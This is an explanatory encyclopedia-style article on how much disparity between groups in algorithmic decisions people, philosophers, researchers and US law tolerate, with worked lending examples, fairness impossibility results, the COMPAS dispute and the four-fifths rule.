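# Tolerance for Unequal Algorithmic Outcomes

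## What does it mean to tolerate an unequal outcome?

Tolerance for unequal algorithmic outcomes is the extent to which people and institutions accept, or laws allow, gaps in how an algorithm treats different groups. Algorithms help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or bail. They seldom treat groups exactly alike, so someone has to judge how large a gap is acceptable. Computer scientists, lawyers, survey researchers and moral philosophers work on that question, but they do not always mean the same thing by "tolerance".

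Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 400 from the first and 320 from the second. The selection rate, the share of a group that gets the positive decision, is 40% for the first group and 32% for the second. The gap is 8 percentage points when expressed as a difference, or 0.80 when expressed as an impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher.

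This kind of gap is called a disparity, which is a measured difference between groups in how often they get an outcome or suffer an error. Parity is a disparity of exactly zero on a chosen measure. The lender's selection rates fall short of parity. Whether that counts against the lender depends on the tolerance limit, which is the largest disparity that someone treats as acceptable. The lender passes if the limit is 10 points but fails if it is 5.

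The tolerance limit and the cut-off are different, though easy to confuse. The cut-off is the score above which the algorithm gives a positive decision. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains how a lender would choose one when the score is an applicant's estimated chance of repayment. If a wrong approval costs as much as a wrong refusal, the best cut-off is one half. If defaults cost more than lost customers, the lender should set it higher. None of this reasoning involves groups, so a lender can have a good reason for its cut-off without having any view on how large a gap between groups it would accept.

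Selection rates also don't show whether the decisions were right. Four more measures take this into account. For the lender, the predicted event is repayment and a "flag" is an approval.

- The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted event is in fact true (applicants who would repay).
- The false positive rate is, among people for whom the event is not true, the share whom the algorithm wrongly flags (people who would default but get a loan).
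- The miss rate is, among people for whom the event is true, the share whom the algorithm does not flag (good borrowers whom the lender turns away).
- Precision is, among people whom the algorithm flags, the share for whom the event is true (approved borrowers who repay).

Suppose that 500 applicants in the first group and 400 in the second would repay, and that 350 and 280 of them are among those the lender approves. (A real lender could only estimate some of this, since it never sees whether the people it refused would have paid.)

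| Measure | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 40% | 32% | 8 points |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 6.7% | 3.3 points |
| Miss rate | 30% | 30% | none |
| Precision | 87.5% | 87.5% | none |

In the same 2,000 decisions, the two groups have equal miss rates and precision but different selection rates and false positive rates. When base rates differ, an imperfect algorithm generally cannot close every gap at once. So a tolerance limit means little without a stated measure, and that measure needs to be defined carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the share of mistakes among everyone predicted to have the trait, which is a different quantity from the one used here. By that definition, both groups would have a false positive rate of 12.5%, and that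 disparity would disappear.

### Four things called tolerance

Sometimes "tolerance" refers to what people actually put up with. Applicants whom the lender refuses may complain, go elsewhere or do nothing, and researchers can observe what they do. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) reports experiments in which participants, playing pirates, received a share of some treasure. In three versions, the researchers asked "Do you find your share acceptable?" and counted the people who clicked yes. In two others, they offered a swap with another pirate and counted the people who declined. The two tests need not agree, since a person can find a share acceptable and still trade it for a better one. Both measure acceptance, which is whether people put up with an outcome, rather than acceptability, which is whether they have good reason to.

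That is a moral claim, and the size of the gap alone does not settle it. *Relative notions of fairness*, the next chapter of the same textbook, describes an employer that requires an accounting credential which some groups hold more often than others. If the credential has no bearing on the work, requiring it can amount to selecting by group. If the job does need it, the employer is blameless on a narrow view of equal opportunity, which requires only that employers treat similar people similarly as they now are, even though hiring rates differ. On a broader view, society should let people of similar ability and ambition reach similar success, so the reasons some groups hold the credential more often also matter. The lender's 8-point gap could likewise come from a sound reading of repayment records or from a criterion that has nothing to do with repayment.

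Some moral tests have a tolerance limit built into their wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for disadvantaged groups and its makers could improve it without "unreasonably compromising" predictions for advantaged ones. Under this test, advantaged groups must bear some loss of accuracy, but the word "unreasonably" does not specify how much.

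Legal tolerance is the inequality that courts and regulators allow. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule in US employment regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally do not if it is above four-fifths. Neither provision covers the lender's ratio of exactly 0.80, and the rule applies to hiring, not loans.

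Statisticians and engineers use the word for a margin of error in a formula. Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021), in slides for a computer science course, start from strict equality of acceptance rates between groups a and b:

P(R = 1 | A = a) = P(R = 1 | A = b)

Here R = 1 stands for acceptance and A for the applicant's group. They then relax the condition by a margin ε of 0.2, which they connect to the four-fifths rule, so the lower rate must be at least 1 − ε, or 80%, of the higher. The lender is exactly at the threshold and would fail with one fewer approval in the second group. Any test for equality needs a margin like this because two selection rates almost never match exactly. But the algebra works equally well with 0.05 or 0.5, and whether the margin applies to the ratio or the difference between rates matters as much as its size. If the same 0.2 applied to the difference, a lender that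 approved 30% of one group and 12% of the other would pass, with an impact ratio of 0.40.

An outcome can be tolerable in one of these senses and intolerable in another. Suppose the second group's applicants never learn how the first group fared, and the lender's scores depend partly on a detail unrelated to repayment. The applicants may well put up with their refusals, and the outcome passes the engineer's check, but the moral objection is as strong as it would be if the applicants knew. Much confusion in this area comes from switching between senses, for instance when a company reads "within tolerance" on a dashboard and writes "acceptable" in a press release.

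### Tolerating what one objects to

In philosophy the word has a narrower meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, which draws heavily on the philosopher Rainer Forst, gives toleration three components. First, the person who tolerates something must object to it; otherwise her attitude is indifference or approval. Second, she must have reasons to let it stand that outweigh her objection in the circumstances, although, as *Between Domination and Justice* puts it, these reasons "do not cancel the reasons for objecting." Third, there must be a limit, the point at which the reasons for rejecting it become stronger than the reasons for accepting it.

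In the lender's case, the objection might be that the second group gets fewer loans because of undeserved poverty. A reason to let the gap stand might be that closing it would leave people with debts they cannot repay. The gap would pass the limit of toleration if it were so large, or its cause so bad, that this reason no longer justified letting it stand.

This structure separates what one agrees with, what one finds wrong but tolerable, and what one rejects outright. A tolerance limit on disparity marks only the second boundary, between the tolerable and the intolerable. A gap of half a point might bother nobody, while a gap of 8 points might be wrong but still tolerable. In that case, a lender that stays under the limit has not shown that its outcome is fair, and the objection to the gap remains a reason to narrow it when there is an easy way to do so. On this account, someone who thinks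 the 8 points are entirely justified agrees with the gap rather than tolerating it.

Toleration must also be voluntary. A person who puts up with something only because she is powerless against it is enduring it, and an applicant who quietly accepts a refusal because no other lender will see her seems to be in that position. The encyclopedia's entry adds that a minority without power can still be tolerant if it would not interfere even if it had the power to. Toleration therefore depends on what people would do if they had the power, which makes it hard to infer from behaviour. If people in the second group stay silent, they may be tolerating the outcome, enduring it, indifferent to it or unaware of the figures.

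The idea also fits algorithms awkwardly. In one classic conception of toleration, which the entry illustrates with the Edict of Nantes of 1598, a powerful authority lets a minority live by its own beliefs as long as the minority accepts a lower standing. With a lending algorithm, the powerful party produces the gap and the applicants have to tolerate it. Another conception in the entry, based on mutual respect, fits better. Under it, the norms that govern rights and the distribution of resources should be ones that all parties can equally accept.

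None of this sets a numerical limit. Forst calls toleration a "normatively dependent" concept, meaning that the reasons for objecting, accepting and rejecting must all come from elsewhere, such as a theory of justice. Balint and Kukathas disagree and treat toleration as a value in its own right. Even if they are right, it is hard to see how a lender could use that value alone to choose between a limit of 5 points and one of 10.

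### A survey that sorts fairness by tolerance

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2024) organise a survey of the technical literature around tolerance. They define it as "the degree to which variations in fairness outcomes are acceptable" and divide it into three levels: zero tolerance where the law forbids discrimination, limited tolerance where only ethical norms apply, and flexible tolerance where it is a matter of individual taste.

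The legal level covers discrimination by race, gender and other protected traits. Examples include a recruitment system at Amazon that learned from past data to favour men, and COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, which overestimated the risk for Black defendants. A health care algorithm also gave Black patients the same risk level as white patients who were less ill; correcting it would have raised the percentage of Black patients who got additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Luo and colleagues argue that the aim in all such cases must be to eliminate the discrimination completely.

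Their ethical level covers harms that social norms condemn but the law does not yet clearly cover. Recommendation algorithms amplified false news during the 2016 US presidential election. Pricing algorithms in simulations learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and some sellers charge returning customers more than new ones. The personal level is mostly about recommender systems, the software that picks what to show a user next. Some users are happy with whatever is popular, others want surprises, and even a fan of a television series may tire of constant recommendations for it. They see no single right amount of correction at this level, because users differ.

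The scheme rests on the sensible intuition that different gaps call for different standards. Its levels correspond roughly to what the law allows, what is morally acceptable and what people put up with, but it has no separate level for the margin statisticians allow.

The levels sort disparities more by subject area than by degree. The survey reports that riders in communities with a higher proportion of non-white residents tend to pay more for ride-hailing, but it files this racial disparity under ethical tolerance because the topic is pricing. Under zero tolerance, it describes a method for making recommendations less dependent on gender that trades information loss against "a certain amount of fairness". It also credits techniques that achieved "substantial mitigation" of gender stereotypes in language software with establishing zero tolerance, although substantial mitigation leaves some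 stereotyping in place. "Zero" evidently describes the researchers' aim, not the disparity that remains. At the personal level, the survey discusses small merchants whom ranking algorithms hide from shoppers. The shopper's taste is an odd standard for how much of this is tolerable, since the merchant bears the loss.

The survey also offers no way to set a limit at any level, though it does contain measures of inequality. One, by Zhu and colleagues, takes the chance that each group of items will appear near the top of a ranking and divides the standard deviation of those chances by their mean, so that zero is parity. The same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.36, or about 0.11, for the lender's approval rates of 40% and 32%. Readers can't work out whether 0.11 is too much, because the survey doesn't specify how much inequality "limited" and "flexible" allow, or for whom. Luo and colleagues do list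 the definition of ethical rules for different fields as an open problem, and a survey doesn't have to solve the problems it describes.

The claim that the law has zero tolerance is the weakest part. Read charitably, it means that the law forbids all discrimination, but a disparity alone does not amount to discrimination. The four-fifths rule generally allows a shortfall of up to a fifth. Even disparate-impact law, which covers neutral policies with unequal effects, targets only effects that no legitimate rationale justifies.

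US federal law has recently become even more tolerant of gaps like the one in the lender example. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, decided in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the federal law against credit discrimination does not authorise disparate-impact liability at all. The rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Under the Bureau's reading, a gap that arises from neutral criteria, without any intent to discriminate, does not breach that statute, whether it is 8 points or 30. Civil rights and community development groups sued over this reading in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). New Jersey, by contrast, has its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders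 have asked a federal court to strike down, according to Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026).

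## Why settle for less than exact equality?

A lender that wanted exact equality would first have to decide what to equalise. The lender with 1,000 applicants in each group could close its gaps in selection rates and false positive rates only by creating gaps in other measures, because the measures are mathematically related. Researchers who studied educational and employment tests faced the same problem in the 1960s and 1970s, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). The problem became a public controversy in 2016, over COMPAS.

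### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years, and treated any score above 4 as a flag. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones (the false positive rate). Among those who did reoffend, it failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white ones (the miss rate). ProPublica, whose figures are recomputed in the notebook *fair test.ipynb*, concluded that the tool was biased.

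Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, analysed the same data and rejected ProPublica's finding of racial bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* was published under the name equivant, which its products now carry. The company relied largely on precision, the share of defendants rated high-risk who went on to reoffend, which was about the same for each group. ProPublica replied that things "look very different" from the defendants' perspective, particularly for those whom the tool wrongly marks as future criminals.

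The two sides were answering different questions. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often people with high scores reoffend, which is precision. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway, which is the false positive rate.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters made a mistake in assembling their two-year dataset, which put the reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The mistake distorts precision but has little effect on false positive and miss rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

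### Why the gaps cannot all close

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an algorithm in COMPAS's position could not have satisfied both sides. For any group, and any algorithm that makes yes-or-no predictions,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

where FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate. The identity follows from counting. The algorithm correctly flags a share p × (1 − miss rate) of the group. Each correct flag comes with (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p turns this into a share of the people for whom the event is not true.

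Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and the algorithm has a precision of 85% and a miss rate of 30% in both. For the first group, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the false positive rate is 12.4%. For the second, p/(1 − p) is 0.43 and the false positive rate is 5.3%. With precision and miss rates equal, the difference in base rates produces this 7-point gap without anyone choosing it. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

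In the Broward County data, Chouldechova found that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Combining these rates with ProPublica's error rates implies that about 63% of the Black defendants labeled high risk reoffended, compared with about 59% of the white defendants given that label. The parity Northpointe defended was therefore a gap of about 4 points, small enough to be treated as equality, while the error rates differed by roughly 20 points.

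The base rates explain only part of the 21-point gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. With a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in both groups, the false positive rates would have been 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 points. The identity linking these rates makes some gap unavoidable, but the size of COMPAS's gap also depended on its unequal miss rates. Separate cut-offs for the two groups could have brought those miss rates closer together.

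Using separate cut-offs to level the error rates can widen the gap in precision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with base rates of 50% and 30% and a score that means the same probability in both groups. With a common cut-off of 0.50, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, the miss rates are 28.2% and 52.6%, and precision is fairly close, at 73.1% and 68.5%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 brings its false positive rate to 26.9% and its miss rate to 26.6%, both nearly level with the first group's. But by the identity, the second group's precision then falls to about 54%, 19 points below the first group's.

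Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a cut-off. If base rates differ, a score cannot both mean the same probability in each group and have the same average in each group among people with the same outcome, unless it predicts perfectly. Matsui Smola and Smola extend this to three common ideals: equal distributions of scores, equal error rates at every cut-off, and scores that mean the same thing in each group. When base rates differ, only a perfect or a useless score can satisfy any two of them.

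All these results assume fixed base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead lets people choose how to behave in response to the rule. Equal error rates and equal precision can then hold at the same time, even when groups face different costs. The identity still applies, so an imperfect algorithm can satisfy both only if people's responses make the base rates equal. That may be a realistic hope for tax compliance, but it is much less realistic for a disease.

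### How much room a small tolerance gives

The impossibility results concern gaps of exactly zero. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, suppose the algorithm becomes slightly more cautious about flagging the first group, so that its precision for that group rises to 90% and its miss rate to 35%. The first group's false positive rate falls from 12.4% to 7.2%, while the second group's stays at 5.3%.

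| Measure | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Miss rate | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| False positive rate | 7.2% | 5.3% | 1.9 points |

With a tolerance limit of 5 points, the algorithm now passes on all three measures. Per 1,000 people in the first group, the change removes about 25 correct flags and 26 wrong ones, so overall accuracy barely changes. But if flagged people get loans, 25 more good borrowers go without one and nobody in the second group gains. That comes close to levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

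In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) asked how much room such limits create in general. Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues measured how close to equal the base rates, or how close to perfect the prediction, must be. They began with false positive rates, miss rates and accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right.

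Let the base rates differ by d, and let each of the three gaps be at most γ. A group's overall error rate is the average of its miss rate and its false positive rate, weighted by p and 1 − p. Even if both groups had the same miss rate and the same false positive rate, their overall error rates would differ by d × |miss rate − FPR|, because the two kinds of error carry different weights in each group. The limit on accuracy allows a difference of γ. Letting the miss rates and false positive rates differ between the groups can offset up to another γ. This gives

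|miss rate − FPR| ≤ 2γ/d

On a square with the miss rate along one side and the false positive rate along the other, the pairs that meet this condition form a strip along the diagonal. The strip leaves out two triangles, which together have an area of (1 − 2γ/d)². When 2γ ≤ d, the area of the strip is therefore

1 − (1 − 2γ/d)² = 4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

For a base-rate gap of 0.2, a limit of 1 point gives an area of 0.19, and a limit of 5 points gives 0.75. At zero the strip shrinks to a line with no area, which is the impossibility theorem again. (The formula is slightly generous near the edges of the square, where one group's rate would have to fall below zero to offset the other's.)

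Bell and colleagues found no such formula for precision, so they divided the rates into steps of one percentage point. A computer then counted the combinations of false positive rates, miss rates and precision that stay within the limit, across all pairs of base rates. With zero tolerance it found 3,640, all for groups with equal base rates. It found 199,314 with a 10-point limit. The totals depend on the size of the steps, so the comparison matters more than either number. With a 5-point limit, there were many feasible combinations as long as base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

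They then turned to five real datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese school results, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes screening and a US census survey. For each outcome and each way of grouping people, they asked whether it was possible to flag a given share of the people, with a precision of at most 70%, so that the groups' false positive rates, miss rates and precision all stayed within a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2. They also required that fairness cost no precision. Some of the results:

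| Outcome | Groups | Base rates | Shares flagged that allow a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (US) | Sex | 44.3% and 48.7% | All |
| Travel time (US) | Race, four groups | 48.5% to 69.2% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes risk | Sex | 90.1% and 44.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian exam | Sex | 4.3% and 10.7% | None |
| German exam | Rural and urban | 27.0% and 8.6% | None |
| Loan default | Education, three groups | 10.5% to 25.4% | None |

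Only the last three of the 32 combinations had no solution at any share. The Ukrainian exam had none even though its base rates were just 6.4 points apart, while travel time had solutions with a difference of more than 20 points. The identity may explain why rare outcomes are harder. Its first term, p/(1 − p), grows by half when the base rate goes from 40% to 50%, but more than doubles from 10% to 20%. So a base-rate gap that looks small in points is little reassurance to a lender for whom default is rare.

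Given these results, Dai and Xiao (2025) recommend in *Embracing Contradiction* that developers keep conflicting measures and set a tolerance band for each, because dropping a measure also drops the view of fairness behind it. In the COMPAS case, dropping the false positive rate would have excluded the defendants' view. Tolerance lets developers take several parties' objections into account at once, though it fully meets none of them.

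### Feasible numbers and working models

Each point in the strip is a pair of error rates, and a developer may be unable or unwilling to build a model that has them. An algorithm that flags people at random has a miss rate and a false positive rate that add up to 100%. The strip is symmetrical about the line formed by these random algorithms, so exactly half of its area belongs to algorithms that do worse than chance. The figure of 0.75 therefore greatly overstates how much choice a lender has if it wants to make good loans. Bell and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that many of the combinations they counted have a precision above the base rate, which means the flags are informative.

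The tests on real data have a related weakness. The computer knew every outcome when it picked whom to flag, whereas a lender has to predict them. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, object that the approach assumes a classifier could produce any assignment of labels. Their method instead uses a trained model's scores to work out which error rates it can achieve for each group, then picks the most accurate combination that respects the limits. To reach those rates, it sets separate cut-offs and changes a few decisions at random, about 6% of them on COMPAS data and 3% on US income data.

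With a 5-point limit on gaps between groups in selection rates, miss rates, false positive rates and precision, accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on COMPAS and from 79% to 69% on the income data. The precision gap averaged 7 points on both datasets, but Jiang and Dobriban count this as meeting the limit because it is within the noise of their repeated trials. Even a method given the test answers reached only 62% and 69%, so better engineering would have recovered little of the lost accuracy.

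A seven-point loss of accuracy is large for COMPAS. By Chouldechova's figures, about 46% of the defendants reoffended, so a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 54% of the time. The limits remove roughly half of the model's advantage over that rule.

Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, are more optimistic. Their method sorts scores into bins and moves some people to neighbouring bins to shrink gaps in selection rates, error rates and precision at the same time. In one comparison, the largest error-rate gap in any bin fell from 3.3 points to 1.4 and the selection gap from 2.1 to 1.1. The model's ability to rank people correctly barely changed, from 0.832 to 0.831 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But those gaps were small to begin with, and the largest precision gap stayed at about 15 points. When Jiang and Dobriban applied the same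 method to COMPAS with a 5-point limit, it left gaps of more than 20 points in selection and error rates. They attribute its difficulties to cut-offs it effectively fixes in advance.

Together, the experiments suggest that a developer can often meet several limits at once, but that how much they must give up to do so depends heavily on how far apart the groups start. Bell and colleagues' counts show where looking for a fair model is worthwhile, but give little guidance on how much the developer would have to give up.

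### What a limit leaves unchecked

A loose limit may also do little to ensure equality. Bell and colleagues give an example in which false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% pass a 5-point limit, although one group suffers twenty times as many false alarms, so they used ratios in their tests on real data. But whether results pass a ratio test can depend on how they are expressed. Miss rates of 2% and 4% have a ratio of 0.5, which falls well short of a limit of 0.8, while the same results expressed as the share of people correctly flagged, 98% and 96%, pass easily.

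A small measured gap can be misleading if the data are unsuitable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled past data to equalise base rates. Their model then seemed to reach parity on the usual measures, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

A third difficulty is that an algorithm can meet every limit on a list but fail one the list omits. The example with base rates of 50% and 30% passed a 5-point limit on three measures, but its selection rates are 36.1% and 24.7%, an impact ratio of 0.68. Its accuracy is 78.9% for the first group and 87.3% for the second.

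The same pattern appears in Jiang and Dobriban's results. On COMPAS, their method held the gaps in four measures near 5 points, but the gap in false omission rates grew from 3 points to 15. The false omission rate is the share of people not flagged by the algorithm for whom the event is true. In the income data, they then limited the gaps in false omission rates, precision and miss rates to 10 points and left the other two measures unconstrained. Accuracy fell by 21 points, the gap in selection rates grew from 24 points to 48, and the gap in false positive rates grew from 9 points to 57.

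Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist can avoid this problem. They treat a fairness criterion as a requirement that some function of people's characteristics have the same average in both groups. (For equal selection rates, the function is 1 for people whom the algorithm selects and 0 for everyone else.) They represent the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions, and each criterion measures the arrow's length in one direction. If every criterion on the list comes out at zero, the arrow must point in a direction that the list does not cover, and a criterion aligned with it will fail. This is true even when base rates are equal.

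Adding tolerance limits doesn't make the checklist sufficient. If m independent criteria each hold to within ε, some other criterion still fails whenever the total difference between the groups exceeds √m × ε. With four criteria and a limit of 0.05, that threshold is 0.10.

It is less clear how much this should worry anyone. Under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data violates some criterion, even if it wrongs nobody, such as one group of applicants being slightly older. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that a finite list of criteria can be enough if people can agree on a limited set of differences that matter. On COMPAS data, the difference that remained after only two criteria was too small to measure, although those two were the mathematically best choices rather than the ones auditors normally use. The theorem does mean that passing every test on a list is not enough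 to conclude that an algorithm is fair.

Another result in the same paper is more directly useful to someone setting a limit, because it gives a minimum price. Take the gap in selection rates and add the larger of the gaps in miss rates and false positive rates. The sum must be at least

d × (1 − miss rate − FPR)

in each group. The expression in brackets measures how well the algorithm separates people for whom the event is true from the rest. With base rates 20 points apart and a 5-point limit on every gap, it can be at most 50 points. In the example above it is 58 points for the first group and 65 for the second, so at least one gap had to exceed the limit. A lender in that position has to accept a larger gap or a less informative algorithm.

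### Gaps that need no tolerance

Even so, any particular gap may still be avoidable. Paul Ohm's Jotwell review, *Debunking AI's Supposed Fairness-accuracy Tradeoff* (2024), discusses *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, an article by Black, Koepke and colleagues. They argue that fairness and accuracy may conflict in a model that is as accurate as possible, but that real developers stop well before that point, once a model is good enough for their purposes. Many other models would have been about as accurate but made their mistakes on different people, and some would have had smaller disparities. A developer might find one by changing a setting, dropping a variable or preparing the data differently.

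Some evidence suggests that a single gap can be closed with little loss of performance. Bell and colleagues cite work by Rodolfa and colleagues, who equalised miss rates in four public-policy problems without losing precision. Jiang and Dobriban also tested an existing method that limits only the selection gap. On COMPAS, it cut that gap from 28 points to 6 and lowered accuracy by one point, but the precision gap rose from 7 points to 15. Closing one gap more efficiently doesn't help people whose complaint concerns another, and searching can't remove the constraint that the identity imposes.

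An avoidable gap is harder to justify than an unavoidable one. The usual reason for tolerating a disparity is that closing it would make the model less accurate. If an equally accurate model with a smaller gap is available, and it does not open a worse gap elsewhere, the only reason left is the time, money and computing power needed to look for it. Under a 5-point limit, a developer whose gap is 4 points has no incentive to check whether it could be 1 point with no loss of accuracy.

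Someone therefore has to search for a less discriminatory alternative. In US employment cases about unequal effects, the person suing normally has to show that one existed. With an algorithm, that may mean obtaining the employer's training data and rebuilding its models, which Ohm calls a "daunting path". Black and colleagues would rather have employers show that they searched during development, when a search is easiest. They find some judicial precedent for this but concede that courts have not broadly adopted it. Courts would also have to decide how close an alternative must come to the original model's accuracy, and how much effort a developer must put into the search.

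## How large a gap do laws and regulators let pass?

In a US employment case, a court considers alternatives to a hiring method only after someone has shown that the method produces a gap large enough to need explaining. Since the 1970s, federal agencies have mostly used the four-fifths rule to judge whether a gap is that large. The rule came from a panel of 32 professionals that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971, and the state published it in 1972. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other federal bodies included the rule in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

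### A trigger for scrutiny

Under the Guidelines, an impact ratio below 0.80 is "generally" evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different rate of selection that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. A smaller difference can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying, so an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose in court. A larger difference may not count if it is based on a handful of people, so a ratio of 0.75 does not necessarily mean the employer has discriminated.

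If the lender were hiring instead of lending, its ratio of exactly 0.80 would pass because only ratios below the threshold fail, but one fewer approval in the group with the lower approval rate would make it fail. Any fixed threshold has this effect somewhere, though few people would say that one more refusal makes a fair process unfair.

The gap in *Bushey v. New York State Civil Service Commission*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1984, was far larger than the threshold allows. On an exam for promotion to prison captain, 25% of minority candidates passed, compared with 50% of the others, a ratio of 0.50. Minority candidates had sued the state over two earlier exams. This time, before they could sue again, the state put their scores on a separate curve so that the two groups' averages matched. That raised the number of minority candidates who passed from 8 to 16, out of 32.

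Other candidates then sued for reverse discrimination. The trial court held that the state should first have considered whether it could defend the exam as job-related. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the statistical disparity was enough to justify a voluntary correction. The trial court still had to decide whether this correction harmed the other candidates unnecessarily.

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin in employment-related tests. Computer scientists usually equalise error rates between groups by setting separate cut-offs, so an employer whose algorithm counts as such a test cannot lawfully use that method.

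### Why a ratio passes some large gaps

Because the four-fifths rule compares selection rates as a ratio, its verdicts can look odd when almost everyone or almost no one is selected.

| Selection rates | Gap | Impact ratio | Verdict | How many times as often the second group is refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 3% | 1 point | 0.75 | Fails | 1.01 |
| 40% and 32% | 8 points | 0.80 | Passes | 1.13 |
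| 50% and 25% | 25 points | 0.50 | Fails | 1.50 |
| 98% and 90% | 8 points | 0.92 | Passes | 5.00 |

An employer that hires 4% of one group and 3% of another fails the Guidelines' test over a difference of one percentage point. An employer that clears 98% of one group and 90% of another passes, although it refuses the second group five times as often. If the Guidelines compared refusal rates instead, the first employer would pass and the second would fail. Neither measure is right for every decision. When jobs are scarce, the chance of getting one matters more, and 3% is a quarter less than 4%. For a background check that nearly everyone passes, the refusal rate matters more.

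The ratio also depends on the cut-off. Suppose scores on a hiring test follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, and the second group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The employer changes nothing but the cut-off:

| First group above the cut-off | Second group above the cut-off | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 2.9% | 0.58 |

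The test favours the first group equally in every row, but it easily meets the rule when the cut-off is low and falls far short when the cut-off is high. An employer could therefore meet the rule at this stage by letting most people through, then choose among them later by some other means.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a state agency's final promotion figures did not excuse a written test that Black candidates passed at a lower rate. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white ones passed the test, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Court reasoned that the people who had failed the test never reached the later stage. The ruling matters for hiring algorithms because they often do the first sorting. Checking only single stages can still miss a large combined gap, since two stages with ratios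 of 0.85 would each pass the four-fifths threshold but together give 0.72.

### What happens after someone finds a gap

Disparate-impact liability, which requires no intent to discriminate, goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither had much to do with performance in the job. The Supreme Court held that this broke Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by Justice Department lawyers who are hostile to much of this doctrine, sets out the three steps that Congress wrote into the statute in 1991:

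1. The person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

At the first step, plaintiffs must show more than a workforce that looks unbalanced. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the plaintiffs compared the mostly nonwhite workers in an Alaskan salmon cannery with the mostly white staff in its other jobs. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because it did not isolate any practice that caused the difference. An algorithm can make this step easier because the employer may have a record of whom the algorithm scored and whom it screened out. If the parts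 of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the statute allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice.

The second step has no numerical threshold. Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", so under the Guidelines employers need a validation study showing that the procedure predicts performance, samples the actual work, or measures a trait that the job requires. A ratio of 0.50 can be lawful if the employer proves its case, but without that proof even 0.75 can be unlawful. US employment law therefore sets no maximum disparity, and the four-fifths rule only limits how large a gap can be before the employer has to justify it.

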